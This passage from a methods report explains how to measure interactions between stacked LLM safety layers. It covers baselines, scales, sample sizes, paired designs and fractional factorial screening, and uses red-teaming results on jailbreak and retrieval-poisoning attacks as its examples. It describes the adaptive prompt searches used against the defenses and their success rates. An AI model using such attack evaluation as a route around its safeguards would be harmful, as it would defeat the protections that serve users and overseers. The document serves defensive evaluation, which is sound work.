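where ρ is the correlation between success against one layer and success against the other. The formula is exact, but ρ also includes everything that the model's own refusals contribute. They sent 800 attack prompts to each of their layers and to the undefended Vicuna-7B. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so attack success was 73.5% with either layer and with no layer. The plain product predicts that the pair would bring it down to 54%, a gain of almost 20 points from two layers that never act (own arithmetic). Since the real joint rate must be 73.5%, the pair seems to fall far short of independence, with a correlation of exactly 1. The product rule with the baseline gives 73.5 × 73.5 / 73.5 = 73.5%, and no interaction.

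Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed the false signal themselves and recommend always scoring the undefended model on the same prompts, but their estimate for false refusals omits this baseline. They calculate that seven layers refusing independently would turn away 81% of the harmless test prompts. Allowing for the 8% that the undefended model already refuses lowers this to 68% (own arithmetic), so the measured 83% is 15 percentage points above the prediction for independent layers, rather than 2.

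### Comparing with the best single layer

Another baseline is the better of the two layers' separate results, min(p₁, p₂), which drug researchers call the highest single agent. For layers that only block, the three baselines correspond to three amounts of overlap in the invented stack.

| Baseline | Attempts both layers stop | Attack success with both on |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rule | 0 | 10% |
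| Product rule | 150 | 25% |
| Best single layer | 300 | 40% |

Beating the best single layer shows that the second layer adds some protection. This helps in deciding whether to add it, but it is a weak test of synergy. At 38%, the pair does slightly better than the check alone and much worse than two independent layers would.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed re-optimized their attack for each configuration, none of the four pairs of layers they tested had a lower attack success rate than its stronger layer alone. One pair combined the filter for unusual tokens, which alone left attack success at the undefended 74%, with the perturbation aggregator, which alone lowered it to 65%. Together, they had a rate of 66%. The best single layer and the product rule both predict 65%, because a layer that does nothing alone contributes a factor of 1. The plain product of the two rates, 74% × 65%, predicts 48%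 (own arithmetic), which would make the pair look badly redundant.

### The three-layer experiment on each scale

The choice of scale reverses the main interaction in Yingyan He's experiment on the building-regulations assistant. With the graph layer off, the assistant correctly answered 91 of 216 poisoned questions with no defense, 185 with the retrieval layer alone, 10 with the generation layer alone, and 42 with both. Yingyan He reported the interaction on the difference scale, and the other two rows of the table are this report's own calculations.

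| Scale | Effect of retrieval, generation off | Effect of retrieval, generation on | Predicted correct answers with both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +43.5 points | +14.8 points | 104 |
| Log-odds | +2.1 | +1.6 | 61 |
| Ratio | × 2.0 | × 4.2 | 20 |

The measured 42 is well below the first two predictions and twice the third. Turning on the generation layer reduces retrieval's effect by about two thirds in percentage points but doubles it as a ratio. The log-odds interaction is about −0.5, the same sign as the interaction in percentage points.

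Both descriptions are true. The difference measures how many more people get a correct answer, while the ratio is evidence about how the generation layer behaves. Switching that layer on cut correct answers from 91 to 10 (11% of the original number) when retrieval was off, and from 185 to 42 (23%) when retrieval was on. The generation layer may confirm correct answers more readily when the retrieval layer has removed the contradictory passages, which would be a real benefit of combining the two.

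The ratio depends heavily on the 10 correct answers in one configuration. If there had been 21, the interaction on that scale would have disappeared. With the graph layer on, the ratio grows only from 1.9 to 2.4, while the log-odds interaction is −0.9 (own arithmetic). The ratio also changes if we count the answers that were not correct. Retrieval reduces these to 25% of their previous number when the generation layer is off but only to 84% when it is on, so by this count retrieval has less effect with the generation layer on.

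Attacks in the same four configurations succeeded 34, 5, 10 and 0 times out of 216. The product rule predicts 5 × 10 / 34 = 1.5 successes with both layers in place. If the true average were 1.5, an experiment of this size would find no successes about 23% of the time, and more often still because the 216 answers come from only 72 questions (own arithmetic). The zero is therefore no evidence of synergy, even though each layer alone let some attacks through.

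The result is not evidence of redundancy either. The difference rule predicts 5 + 10 − 34 = −19 successes, which makes the result 19 answers worse than predicted, but no result could have matched that prediction because the number of successes can't be negative.

Zero also has no logarithm, so the log-odds interaction can't be calculated. Analysts sometimes add half a success to every configuration to avoid this. Doing so here would give a ratio interaction of 0.3, but this apparent strong synergy depends almost entirely on the added half.

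### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Some interactions exist only because of the scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed this with an imaginary memory test. People recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct responses falls more in one condition than in the other. The larger fall may not mean faster forgetting, because the share of correct responses is only an indicator of how much information remains in memory, and the relation between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. The difference in forgetting remained with two of them, disappeared with the third, and reversed with the fourth.

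If we know only that a higher value of the indicator means more of the underlying quantity, we can interpret only crossover interactions, in which one factor's effect disappears or reverses depending on the other factor. Later researchers call other interactions removable, because some order-preserving change of scale makes the effects add up exactly.

For two layers that each lower attack success in both settings of the other, such a scale always exists. The original example, with 38% for both layers, has a redundancy of +28 points. Now suppose we score the configurations for vulnerability, with higher scores for higher attack success:

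| Layers on | Attack success | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10 |
| Safety prompt | 50% | 8 |
| Output check | 40% | 5 |
| Both | 38% | 3 |

The prompt now lowers the score by 2 with or without the check, and the check lowers it by 5 with or without the prompt, so the interaction is zero. But this scale treats a fall from 40% to 38% as equal to a fall from 80% to 50%, and anyone using it would have to justify that.

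No such scale exists for the interference example, where the rate with both layers is 47%, because the prompt helps without the check and makes things worse with it. Any scale that preserves the order of the rates will show one effect as an improvement and the other as a deterioration. VanderWeele and Knol describe an interaction of this kind in a breast cancer trial, where women under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor did better without the drug tamoxifen and all other groups did better with it. Such an interaction matters even with an unlimited budget, because treating everyone would harm some people.

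*Buy three but get only two* states a related rule in its subtitle, that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. Simple algebra shows why an interaction can be removed when it is the smallest effect. Let a and b be one layer's effects with the other layer off and on. Its main effect is (a + b) / 2, and the interaction, halved as Yates defines it, is (b − a) / 2. The interaction is larger than the main effect in absolute size only if a and b have opposite signs, so an interaction smaller than both main effects can't be a crossover.

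The retrieval–generation interaction in Yingyan He's data is removable, since retrieval raises accuracy in both settings and generation lowers it in both. The graph layer does show a crossover with retrieval, since its effect is +2.8 points without retrieval and −1.4 points with it, but both effects are within the noise. A layer that did nothing would produce a crossover like that about half the time, so an experimenter should have convincing evidence of each effect's direction before claiming a crossover.

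Loftus's warning applies most when people use attack success as a proxy for something else, such as a model's robustness. Someone who cares about the number of successful attacks itself already has the right scale.

### Differences for harm, ratios for mechanisms

If every successful attack does about the same harm, the harm avoided for a given number of attacks is proportional to the difference in success rates. VanderWeele and Knol make the equivalent argument about a scarce drug. Suppose the drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three additional people there and five in the second group. A company that can afford an expensive guard model on only one of two products that are attacked equally often faces the same choice, and should compare the percentage-point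 drops in attack success.

*Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes a 2007 statement on reporting observational studies, which describes a consensus that the additive scale is better suited to public health and clinical decisions.

The ratio scale is better for testing whether two layers work independently, because its prediction comes from a model of independent blocking. It also suits an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. In the invented stack, that is 1.25 attempts with no layers. The prompt multiplies this number by 1.6 and the check multiplies it by 2, so under the product rule the attacker needs 4 attempts when both are present. If one success is all the attacker needs, cutting the success rate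 from 2% to 1% doubles the average number of attempts, even though the rate falls by only one percentage point.

Ratios may also carry over better from one setting to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 medical meta-analyses in which effects varied detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that this gap could reflect lower statistical power on the ratio scales. Assuming constant ratios would still be risky for safety layers, because the same likelihood filter stopped every prompt with an optimized suffix and no fluent ones.

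VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both scales, but researchers seldom do. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that they cite, 61% assessed interaction in some form, but only one study reported it on the difference scale. They suspect the reason is convenience, because standard software for logistic regression prints the log-odds interaction automatically. Someone testing safety layers with the same software could easily report only that number too.

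An experimenter should choose the main scale before the first run, since choosing afterward can turn a finding of redundancy into one of synergy. The report should give the attack success rate of every configuration, whichever scale is chosen. In the original example, the safety prompt cuts successful attacks by 37.5% without the output check and by 5% with it, but a reader given only those two figures couldn't tell which configuration is safest or calculate the interaction in percentage points.

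## How many attempts and runs an interaction costs

Every measured success rate has sampling error, and an estimate of the interaction between two layers combines the errors of four rates. An experiment large enough to show that one layer works may therefore be much too small to show how it interacts with another.

### Four errors in one estimate

Suppose n independent attempts face one configuration and each succeeds with probability p. The measured rate then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If each of the four configurations gets its own n attempts, the errors are unrelated, and their variances add up whether the calculation adds or subtracts the rates:

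variance of the interaction = [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁₂(1 − p₁₂)] / n

When all four rates are near 50%, each product is about 0.25, so the variance is about 1/n. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points with 100 attempts per configuration.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually count an effect as detected if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and they plan for 80% power. The true effect must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true effect only 20% of the time. For an interaction of 10 percentage points, 2.8/√n = 0.10, so n = 28² = 784 attempts per configuration, or 3,136 across all four.

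A main effect uses the same four rates but averages two marginal effects, which halves the standard error.

| Effect to detect, with rates near 50% | Standard error | Attempts per configuration | Attempts in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | 0.5/√n | 196 | 784 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 1/√n | 784 | 3,136 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 1/√n | 3,136 | 12,544 |

An interaction therefore needs four times the sample of a main effect of equal size, and 16 times if it is half as large. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) treats half as a reasonable starting assumption. A study with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction. The few such studies that find a significant interaction will overestimate it more than threefold on average. Yates's convention of halving the interaction does not reduce the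 required sample, because it also halves the standard error.

Some of Gelman's readers questioned the assumption, and he worked through alternatives in a second post with the same title (2023). If a treatment's effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, detecting the interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for the main effect. With effects of 10 and 30 it takes 4 times the sample, and with 0 and 40 it takes no larger a sample. A layer that another layer completely duplicates is like the last case, since its effect disappears when the other is on. Strong redundancy therefore takes relatively few attempts to detect, while a small overlap between two good layers takes many.

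Many experimenters start by testing one layer, on and off, and then add a second. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the original test had 80% power and the second factor completely removes the first one's effect, the test for the interaction has 51% power. If the second factor removes only 70% of the effect, the experimenter needs four times as many subjects per group, so a two-group study with 100 subjects becomes a four-group study with 800.

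### One total for every pair

In a larger factorial, the same 3,136 attempts can be used to estimate the interaction between every pair of layers. Suppose an experimenter spreads N attempts evenly over all configurations of seven layers. For any pair, a quarter of the attempts have both layers on, a quarter have only the first, a quarter have only the second, and a quarter have neither. With rates near 50%, the standard error of the pair's average interaction is 2/√N, regardless of the number of other layers.

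Seven layers have 21 pairs and 128 configurations. A full factorial design with 25 attempts per configuration uses 3,200 attempts, enough to detect a 10-point interaction in any pair. Separate four-configuration experiments for the 21 pairs would use 65,856 attempts. The factorial design needs far fewer because each attempt contributes to all 21 estimates.

The saving applies only to interactions averaged over the settings of the other layers. If a company wants to know how two layers interact when the other five are on, only four configurations are relevant. With 25 attempts in each, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 20 points. The average may also be uninformative if one layer stops nearly everything, because success rates are then near zero in the half of the attempts where that layer is on.

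An interaction among three layers is a difference between two pair interactions, so its standard error doubles again, to 4/√N. Detecting a three-layer interaction of 10 percentage points takes 12,544 attempts.

### When attacks rarely succeed

Percentage points are of little use when only 1% of attacks succeed, so the experimenter will usually test the ratio scale. There, the precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of successes. With s successes, the natural logarithm of the rate has a variance of about 1/s. The logarithm of the ratio interaction is

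ln p₁₂ + ln p₀ − ln p₁ − ln p₂

With s successes in each configuration, its variance is 4/s and its standard error is 2/√s. A twofold interaction means that attack success with both layers on is double or half what the product rule predicts. Detecting it with 80% power requires

2.8 × 2/√s = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so s ≈ 65

At a 1% success rate, 65 successes take about 6,500 attempts per configuration. At 0.1%, they take 65,000, or 260,000 for all four.

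The four success rates are rarely equally low, because attacks normally succeed much more often against the undefended system. About 16 successes in the configuration with the lowest rate give roughly the same power, if the other three have plenty. The experimenter should therefore make most of the attempts on the configurations where attacks rarely succeed.

Showing that a rate is low takes far fewer attempts. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts with no harmful answer rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success if the true rate is 1%. Neither zero successes nor a single success is enough for a useful estimate of an interaction. Precise measurement takes many more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*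 (2026) describes experiments with 10,000 samples per harmful request for every combination of attacker, model and grader. A request that works 0.1% of the time would still produce only about 10 successes in that many samples.

Experimenters can make rare successes look common by counting a behavior as a success if any of several attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt becoming about 60% over 90 attempts. This doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, and it can change the interaction. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed with neither layer on, 2% with either layer alone and 1% with both, exactly as the product rule predicts. Over 90 independent attempts, the rates become 97%, 84%, 84% and 60%. The product rule now predicts 72% for the pair, so two independent layers appear to have synergy. Grader errors also accumulate, so a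 grader that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would, after 90 attempts, count about 60% of behaviors that never actually succeed as successes.

### Repeating behaviors and pairing configurations

The calculations so far assume independent attempts, but most experiments use each behavior several times. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked undefended Vicuna-7B in repeated independent searches, results for the same behavior had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. By Kaur's formula for grouped prompts, their 300 attempts on 100 behaviors estimate a single success rate about as precisely as 134 independent attempts would (own arithmetic). More repeats on those behaviors could not raise that figure above 161. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported intervals too narrow.

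The same mistake is common in other evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Achieving the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many attempts (own arithmetic). Python libraries such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate intervals for both grouped and paired data.

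Testing every configuration on the same behaviors recovers much of the lost precision, because a behavior's general difficulty cancels in the difference of differences. If results for the same behavior have a correlation of r between any two configurations, pairing multiplies the variance of the interaction estimate by 1 − r. Alotaibi and Ahmed found an average correlation of 0.585 between the results for different single layers, excluding pairs with the guard model. At that correlation, trying the same 325 behaviors once in each configuration would give the same precision as 784 unpaired behaviors per configuration (own arithmetic).

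For pairs that included the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlation was at most 0.11, so pairing would help very little.

Once the comparison is paired, repeating each behavior becomes worthwhile. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, which extends to an interaction between two layers:

number of behaviors = 7.84 × (ω² + σ²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the interaction to detect and K is the number of attempts per behavior in each configuration. ω² is the variance of the true interaction across behaviors. σ² is the variance between repeated attempts on one behavior, summed over the four configurations. More attempts reduce only the σ² term. In Miller's example with two models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

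With rates near 50% and the correlations from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, ω² is about 0.035 and σ² about 0.38. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take 325 behaviors with one attempt each, or 127 with three attempts each (own arithmetic). These figures are rough because ω² depends on the difference between 0.62 and 0.585, which is well within the experiment's noise. A small pilot with several attempts per behavior would give better values for a particular stack.

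Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many pairs of models. In paired comparisons, differences between a model's repeated answers to the same question usually added more variation than the choice of questions did. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang tested correctness, so the gain for jailbreaks could be different.

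Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between answers, unless people will use the model that way. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with varying degrees of confidence. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, which triples the variance that repeated answers can't remove.

### Computing every subset from one log

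If layers can only block or allow, one graded answer from the undefended model per attempt is enough for all configurations, as long as every layer gives a verdict on the attempt even when another layer has already blocked it. For any subset of layers,

the attack succeeds if the answer is harmful and no layer in the subset blocked the attempt

Suppose 1,000 attempts on an invented stack produce 800 harmful answers, and the log contains these verdicts on them:

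| Layers that blocked the attempt | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Input filter only | 80 |
| Guard model only | 160 |
| Output check only | 140 |
| Input filter and guard model | 60 |
| Input filter and output check | 40 |
| Guard model and output check | 120 |
| All three | 80 |

With only the input filter and the guard model on, 260 attempts (26%) succeed, made up of the 120 that no layer blocked and the 140 that only the output check blocked. The same calculation gives 54% for the input filter alone and 38% for the guard model alone. The interaction is 26 − 54 − 38 + 80 = +14 points, which equals the share of attempts that both layers block (60 + 80 = 140). The product rule predicts 54 × 38 / 80 = 25.7%, so the two layers are close to independent.

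The log also gives a more precise estimate, because the interaction is now a single proportion. Its standard error here is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for four separate samples of 1,000 attempts. Separate samples would need about seven times as many attempts per configuration to match that precision. Running harmless requests through the same procedure gives the false refusal rate of every subset of layers.

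An ordinary production log usually won't be enough, because most systems stop checking a request once one layer blocks it. Collecting every layer's verdict means running the compute-heavy layers on inputs that a lightweight filter would have removed, but this still takes much less compute than repeating the experiment for every subset of layers.

The method fails when a layer changes what another layer or the model receives. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, the safety prompt and the perturbation aggregator do this. The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no layer had refused on its own, and nobody could have predicted those refusals from logs of the layers' separate verdicts. Even so, a seven-layer stack with two layers that alter the input or the generation needs only four sets of answers, one for each on/off combination of those two, instead of 128. The output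 check and any other layer whose input has changed must judge each set separately.

A log also contains only the attacks that produced it. If the attacker optimizes prompts for each configuration, the experimenter has to run the attack again for each one, because the prompts will change.

### The cost of an adaptive search

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack keeps 24 candidate prompts for each behavior and recombines their sentences over 30 generations. With 100 behaviors and three independent repeats, that makes

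30 × 24 × 100 × 3 = 216,000 candidates per configuration

They searched against the undefended model and each of the seven layers separately, using 1.73 million candidate evaluations in total. By this report's calculation, searching against all 128 configurations of the full factorial would take up to 16 times as many, or 27.6 million. At a tenth of a second each, that many evaluations would take one processor 32 days.

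This assumed time is probably too low for some configurations. The search scores most candidates by the probability of the first 12 tokens of a compliant answer, without generating the whole answer. The perturbation aggregator needs several copies of each prompt, and the guard model needed so much computation that Alotaibi and Ahmed had it check only the best candidates, in rounds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that equal numbers of responses don't imply equal computation, since attacks differ in their use of helper models, gradient calculations and response length.

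The 216,000 candidates produce only 300 outcomes per configuration, one for each behavior and repeat. Running the search for more generations may make the attack stronger, but it doesn't add outcomes. Testing a single pair of layers would take four searches, one per configuration, or 864,000 candidates. With the correlations used above, the experiment could detect an interaction of about 11 points near 50% attack success (own arithmetic).

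Experimenters can test more configurations if the attack needs fewer candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used a language model to rewrite prompts after reading the target's replies, with a median of 24 candidates per behavior instead of 720. At that rate, testing all 128 configurations would take about 920,000 candidates (own arithmetic). But this attack succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the undefended model, compared with 74% for the longer search, which leaves less room to measure the layers' effects. An experimenter who needs the stronger attack can reduce the number of candidates by testing a well-chosen fraction of the configurations.

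## Screening many layers with a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the configurations and estimates the layers' effects from those alone. For the seven layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked with their long search, 16 configurations would take about 3.5 million candidate prompts instead of 27.6 million for all 128 (own arithmetic). However, the design combines some effects into a single estimate, and more attacks on the same configurations can't separate them. Fractional designs are useful when a log of verdicts can't supply the result for every configuration, either because a layer changes the input or the answer or because the attacker runs a new search against each configuration.

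### Building a half fraction

The building-regulations assistant that Yingyan He tested has retrieval (R), graph (G) and generation (V) layers. Each can be on (+) or off (−), which gives eight configurations. Multiplying the three signs in each configuration splits the eight into two halves, one where the product is + and one where it is −.

| Layers on | R | G | V | R × G × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
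| Retrieval | + | − | − | + |
| Graph | − | + | − | + |
| Generation | − | − | + | + |
| All three | + | + | + | + |
| None | − | − | − | − |
| Retrieval and graph | + | + | − | − |
| Retrieval and generation | + | − | + | − |
| Graph and generation | − | + | + | − |

Suppose the experimenter runs only the first four rows. Each layer is on in two runs and off in two, and every pair of layers appears once in each of its four on/off combinations, so the comparison looks fair.

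The same four rows come from a simple recipe. List the four settings of retrieval and generation, then set the graph layer to the product of their signs. This rule, G = RV, is the generator of the design. Multiplying both sides by G gives

I = RGV

where I is a column of plus signs, because any sign multiplied by itself is +. This equation is the defining relation, and it shows which effects share an estimate. Multiplying it by R gives R = GV, and multiplying it by V gives V = RG.

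Sharing an estimate in this way is called aliasing. In the first four rows, the graph layer's column is identical to the product of the retrieval and generation columns. Any calculation of the graph layer's effect therefore also includes the interaction of the other two layers:

estimate for the graph layer = G + RV

The last four rows have the defining relation I = −RGV, so the same calculation there gives G − RV.

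### A layer with no effect that looks harmful or helpful

The full experiment found almost no average effect for the graph layer and a large interaction between retrieval and generation. That interaction is −14.6 percentage points of accuracy on poisoned questions, using Yates's definition, which halves interactions. Running only half of the configurations would have given the following main effects (own calculation).

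| Layer | First four rows | Last four rows | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +26.4 | +27.3 | +26.9 |
| Graph | −14.4 | +14.8 | +0.2 |
| Generation | −54.6 | −50.0 | −52.3 |

The graph layer looks clearly harmful in one half of the combinations and clearly helpful in the other. An experimenter who ran only one half could not detect the error from its four results, and asking more questions would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The estimates for retrieval and generation are nearly right because their aliases, GV and RG, are small. The estimate for a weak layer is most at risk of being misleading when two strong layers interact.

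### Seven layers in fewer runs

Larger designs can avoid this confusion. The resolution of a fraction is the number of letters in the shortest product in its defining relation, usually written as a Roman numeral. At resolution III, as with I = RGV, main effects share estimates with two-layer interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are separate from two-layer interactions, but those interactions share estimates with one another. Resolution V, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains, separates all main effects and two-layer interactions, which is enough if no interaction involves three or more layers.

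The table compares standard designs for seven layers. A to F are the sign columns of the first six layers. The design in each row includes every combination of the layers that have no generator.

| Runs | Generators | Resolution | Main effects | The 21 pair interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | none | full factorial | separate from everything | separate from everything |
| 64 | seventh = ABCDEF | VII | share only with a six-layer interaction | share only with five-layer interactions |
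| 32 | sixth = ABCD, seventh = ABDE | IV | free of pairs | 15 free of other pairs, 6 in three twos |
| 16 | fifth = ABC, sixth = BCD, seventh = ACD | IV | free of pairs, share with three-layer interactions | seven groups of three |
| 12 (Plackett-Burman) | a different construction | III | each includes a third of 15 pairs | spread over the main effects |
| 8 | fourth = AB, fifth = AC, sixth = BC, seventh = ABC | III | each shares with three pairs | all inside the main effects |

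The 12-run design belongs to a family that Plackett and Burman proposed in 1946. It keeps the layers' main effects separate from each other, but a third of each pair's interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimate for every layer outside the pair. An interaction as large as the one between retrieval and generation would shift each of the other layers' estimates by about 5 points (own arithmetic). That is smaller than a 15-point shift in one layer's estimate, but it affects all the other layers. *Predicting Performance of Software Configurations* (2019) describes the design as suited to cases where interactions are negligible compared with individual effects, and an experimenter studying interactions between safety layers can't assume this.

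A limited search of the preprint server arXiv found no fractional factorial experiment on AI safeguards. The closest experiments test other parts of AI systems.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics program: a document search, a validity check before the agent may finish, the same check as an optional tool, and a page of notes. They ran eight of the 16 combinations in a resolution IV design. On their validation tasks, the search lowered average similarity to the correct file by 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, while each of the other additions changed it by about 1 point or less.

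The six pair interactions can be estimated only as three sums of two, which come to −1.0, +0.7 and +0.2 points (own arithmetic). These sums are about as large as the three small main effects, and the design can't separate the two interactions in each sum. Ho and colleagues also ran one extra combination (the required check, the tool and the notes), which they said the main effects predict to be best. But the required check has a slightly negative main effect, so the main effects predict a better score for the tool and the notes without it. That combination was already in the fraction and scored 92.1, against 91.1 for the extra one, a difference well within the noise.

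In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a resolution V experiment to test five changes to the design and training of a small language model, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. The defining relation contains all five letters, so each main effect shares its estimate only with a four-way interaction. The 16 combinations have one, three or five changes switched on, so they leave out the model with no changes and every model with exactly one of the five removed.

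This omission matters for safety layers too. A half fraction of five or seven layers built this way contains either the bare system or the full stack, but never both. In Sengupta's experiment, an added gate had an average effect of almost zero, but we can't tell from this whether the full combination would do better without it, because nobody trained that model. Anyone who wants to remove a layer from a running stack should add both the full stack and the stack without that layer to the design.

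Fractional designs become much less efficient when components have more than two settings. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied eight stages of a document-search system, each with two to five options, for 30,720 possible combinations. A full factorial would have cost about $600,000 in calls to commercial models. They planned 242 runs and completed 167, after dropping 63 that used a particular option and losing 12 to time limits.

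Estimating all 28 pair interactions would have required 232 parameters, more than 167 runs can support. Levy and colleagues instead compared the combined system with the sum of the separate improvements. Three changes whose separate improvements to retrieval added up to 47% improved it by 17% when combined. Eight layers that are only on or off would need 37 parameters (own arithmetic), so testing three versions of a guard model in the same screening experiment would substantially increase the number of runs needed.

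Sometimes a limit on response time means that only a few layers can run at once. *TCARD* (2026) constructs designs for this kind of constraint. It applies one to 15 optional instructions in a prompt, with exactly three present in each run, and tests 21 of the 455 possible combinations. The 15 instructions form 105 pairs, so 21 runs are too few to estimate every pair's interaction and can at best rank the instructions by their average effects.

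### The assumption that few effects matter

Fractional designs work well when only a few effects are large (effect sparsity). When several effects share one estimate, an experimenter can then usually attribute it to the most plausible of them, normally the main effect. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) demonstrates this on simulated data with six factors in 12 runs. The data include an interaction and three factors that matter, two of them half as much as the third. If at most four factors matter, an analyst can recover nearly all the important information by ignoring the rest, because the 12 runs contain every combination of any three factors.

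Safety layers partly meet this condition. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven layers the same adversarial prompts, four almost always left the model's own answer in place. But the active layers can still interact strongly, so having few of them doesn't guarantee few active effects.

Sparsity can also depend on the outcome. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) reports the estimated effects of ten factors on four outcomes. The intervals for all ten factors exclude zero for one outcome, but only three do for another. All ten effects could be real, or interactions between the strongest factors could have biased several of the other estimates. A layer that has no effect on the attack success rate may still raise the false refusal rate, so an experimenter should screen on both.

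Assuming sparsity can also distort the estimate of noise. With one run per combination, Sengupta's model had as many coefficients as results, so it left no data for estimating random variation. Lenth's method, which is common in this situation, estimates the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming that most are zero. Its estimate was about six times as large as the variation between repeated runs. Measured against that variation, 10 of the 15 estimated effects stood out from the noise, including six attributed to pairs, while the first analysis had recognized only three. Repeating runs corrected the noise estimate but did not change the aliasing.

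Layers that block independently make sparsity impossible on the percentage-point scale. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p₀ against the bare system, and each of k layers lets through a share f of the attacks that reach it. In the textbook convention, the main effect (m = 1) or the interaction of m layers is

2 × p₀ × ((1 + f) / 2)^(k − m) × (−(1 − f) / 2)^m

The first power comes from averaging over the layers outside the group, and the second comes from switching the layers inside it on and off. Adding a layer to the group multiplies the effect by −(1 − f) / (1 + f). If each layer stops half of the attacks, each order of interaction is a third the size of the previous one. If each layer stops 90%, each order is 82% the size of the previous one, so the interactions shrink slowly.

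If seven independent layers each stop half of attacks and p₀ is 80%, each layer's main effect is −7.1 points. The eight-run design in the table has one run with all seven layers on and seven runs with three on, and it estimates each layer's effect at −2.3 points. The mirror-image design has one run with every layer off and seven with four on, and its estimate is −18.8 points (own arithmetic). The two estimates differ by a factor of eight even though the layers are independent and every rate is exact.

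A dominant layer causes a related problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3% on its own, so half the runs in any balanced design would have attack success at or near zero. The perturbation aggregator lowered attack success by 9 points without the guard model. If the two layers block attacks independently, the aggregator lowers attack success by about 0.4 points with the guard model on, so its main effect is −4.7 points and its interaction with the guard model is +4.3 (own arithmetic). Whenever one layer stops nearly everything, its interaction with each other layer is almost as large as the other layer's main effect. In a resolution III design, a useless third layer whose main effect shares an estimate with this interaction would look about as important as the aggregator.

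### Repairing a screening experiment

A log scale removes the interactions that come from multiplication. In the example with seven independent layers, averaging the logarithms of the success rates correctly shows in both eight-run designs that each layer halves attack success. This method requires some successes in every configuration, but only about 6 attempts in 1,000 succeed with all seven layers on.

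The log scale also fails if the layers' effects don't multiply. In Yingyan He's data, the estimated factor by which the graph layer multiplies correct answers is 1.37 from one half fraction, 0.85 from the other, and 1.08 from all eight configurations (own arithmetic). The half that gives 1.37 is the same half that made the layer look harmful in percentage points.

If one layer, such as a guard model, blocks most attacks, the experimenter can turn it off while screening the others. Every run then has enough successful attacks to compare, and six remaining layers fit into a 16-run design of resolution IV. But the results describe a stack without the guard model, and the other layers may perform differently on the few attacks that get past it. The experimenter should therefore turn the guard model back on and retest the layers that did well.

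A fold-over repeats the original fraction with every layer's on/off setting reversed. This flips the sign of each layer's column but leaves the product of any two columns unchanged, so averaging a layer's estimates from the two fractions cancels the pair interactions. For the graph layer, the average of −14.4 and +14.8 is +0.2. Half the difference, −14.6, is the interaction between retrieval and generation. With three layers, the fold-over completes the full factorial, so it saves no runs. With seven, it turns the eight-run design into the 16-run design of resolution IV.

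Three-layer interactions remain. In the example with seven independent layers, the 16 runs together give −10.5 points per layer instead of the true −7.1.

Alternatively, the added runs can reverse only one layer. This separates that layer's main effect and all its pair interactions from the other main effects and pair interactions. It is useful when the first runs suggest that one layer is involved in every apparent effect.

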